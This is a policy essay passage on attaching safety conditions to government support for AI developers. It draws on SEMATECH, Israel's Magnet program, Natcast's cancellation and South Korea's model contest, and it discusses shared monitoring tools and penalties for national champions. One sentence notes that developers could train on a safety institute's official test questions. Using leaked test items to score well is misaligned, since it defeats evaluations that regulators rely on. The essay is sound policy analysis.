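Japan's leading chipmakers took part in a joint research program with MITI from 1976 to 1980. American chipmakers and their government set up a similar consortium, SEMATECH, in 1987. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their own research spending by about $300 million, which they saw as evidence that the companies had stopped duplicating each other's work. If AI developers in a shared program cut their own safety spending, they could be duplicating less work, or each could be leaving the work to the others. A program should therefore require developers to keep up their own safety work as well as contribute to the shared effort.

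Developers could share monitoring software and methods for finding faults without giving rivals their models. If each of South Korea's three remaining teams contributed 5% of its chips, a joint laboratory would have about 150 chips. The isolated test facility that the country's safety institute has requested would be a good place to start, because the institute plans to equip it and let companies use it. The institute should not share the questions for its official tests, since developers could train on them.

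A government can also require the companies it supports to share the benefits with others. Israel's Magnet program funds groups of companies and universities, which must offer the resulting products to any interested local party without charging monopoly prices. An AI program could require its champions to make their safety tools available to developers that receive no support. Britain's AI Security Institute takes a more open approach by funding outside researchers through the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund it launched in 2025 with partners including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic.

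Public consortia are vulnerable to political change. The US Commerce Department awarded the nonprofit Natcast $7.4 billion to run a national semiconductor research center, and Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions as members. In August 2025 the department canceled the award, saying that the government had set up Natcast illegally. Natcast closed the next month. GAO estimates that the government lost at least two years of planning time and $64.1 million by changing its approach. A safety laboratory funded by several governments would be harder for any one of them to close.

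### Firms that refuse and champions the state cannot drop

Firms can turn down money if they dislike the conditions. In June 2009, ten large American banks repaid $68 billion of government rescue money, partly to escape limits on executive pay. Naver also chose not to re-enter South Korea's contest, though perhaps for other reasons. The newsletter neiscenter, in *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, warns that badly designed social conditions can make a program too burdensome to join.

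The conditions proposed here would cost developers little compared with the support they receive. If safety work took 5% of a South Korean team's chips, the team would still have chips worth about 38 billion won. A ministry could also let developers choose between publishing their weights and doing more testing, or keeping them private and accepting closer monitoring. Reid, writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, calls such menus promising but notes that there is little evidence on how well they work.

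A careless developer has the most to lose from a safety condition, so it is the most likely to refuse the funding. Funding conditions therefore can't replace a law that covers every developer. They are more useful for trying out a standard on a few firms before it becomes a legal requirement.

A state with a single champion is a harder problem, because dropping the champion would end the program. In August 2026, South Korea's ministry was doubtful about spreading its chips over several teams and might concentrate on one large model, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). By late September it was reviewing whether to hold the contest's last evaluation, Nam reports, though the minister said the project would continue. If South Korea ends up with one champion, it will be in the same position as Japan with Noetra.

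Intel's experience suggests that a government may relax the conditions it sets for a national champion. Intel is the closest thing the United States has to one in advanced chipmaking, and the government removed its milestones in return for shares. The government chose this exchange, so the case doesn't prove that it had no alternative. But a state in this position has reason to relax the terms, both because it owns part of the company and because it has no other champion.

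Smaller penalties are more believable. A ministry with one champion probably won't take away all of the champion's chips, but it might withhold 10% of them until the developer fixes a fault. It could also give a smaller developer, such as Motif or Naver in South Korea, enough support to take over part of the work. If the law required an outside tester to decide when the champion had failed, and the chips were then withheld automatically, the minister would not have to choose between enforcing the standard and protecting the program.
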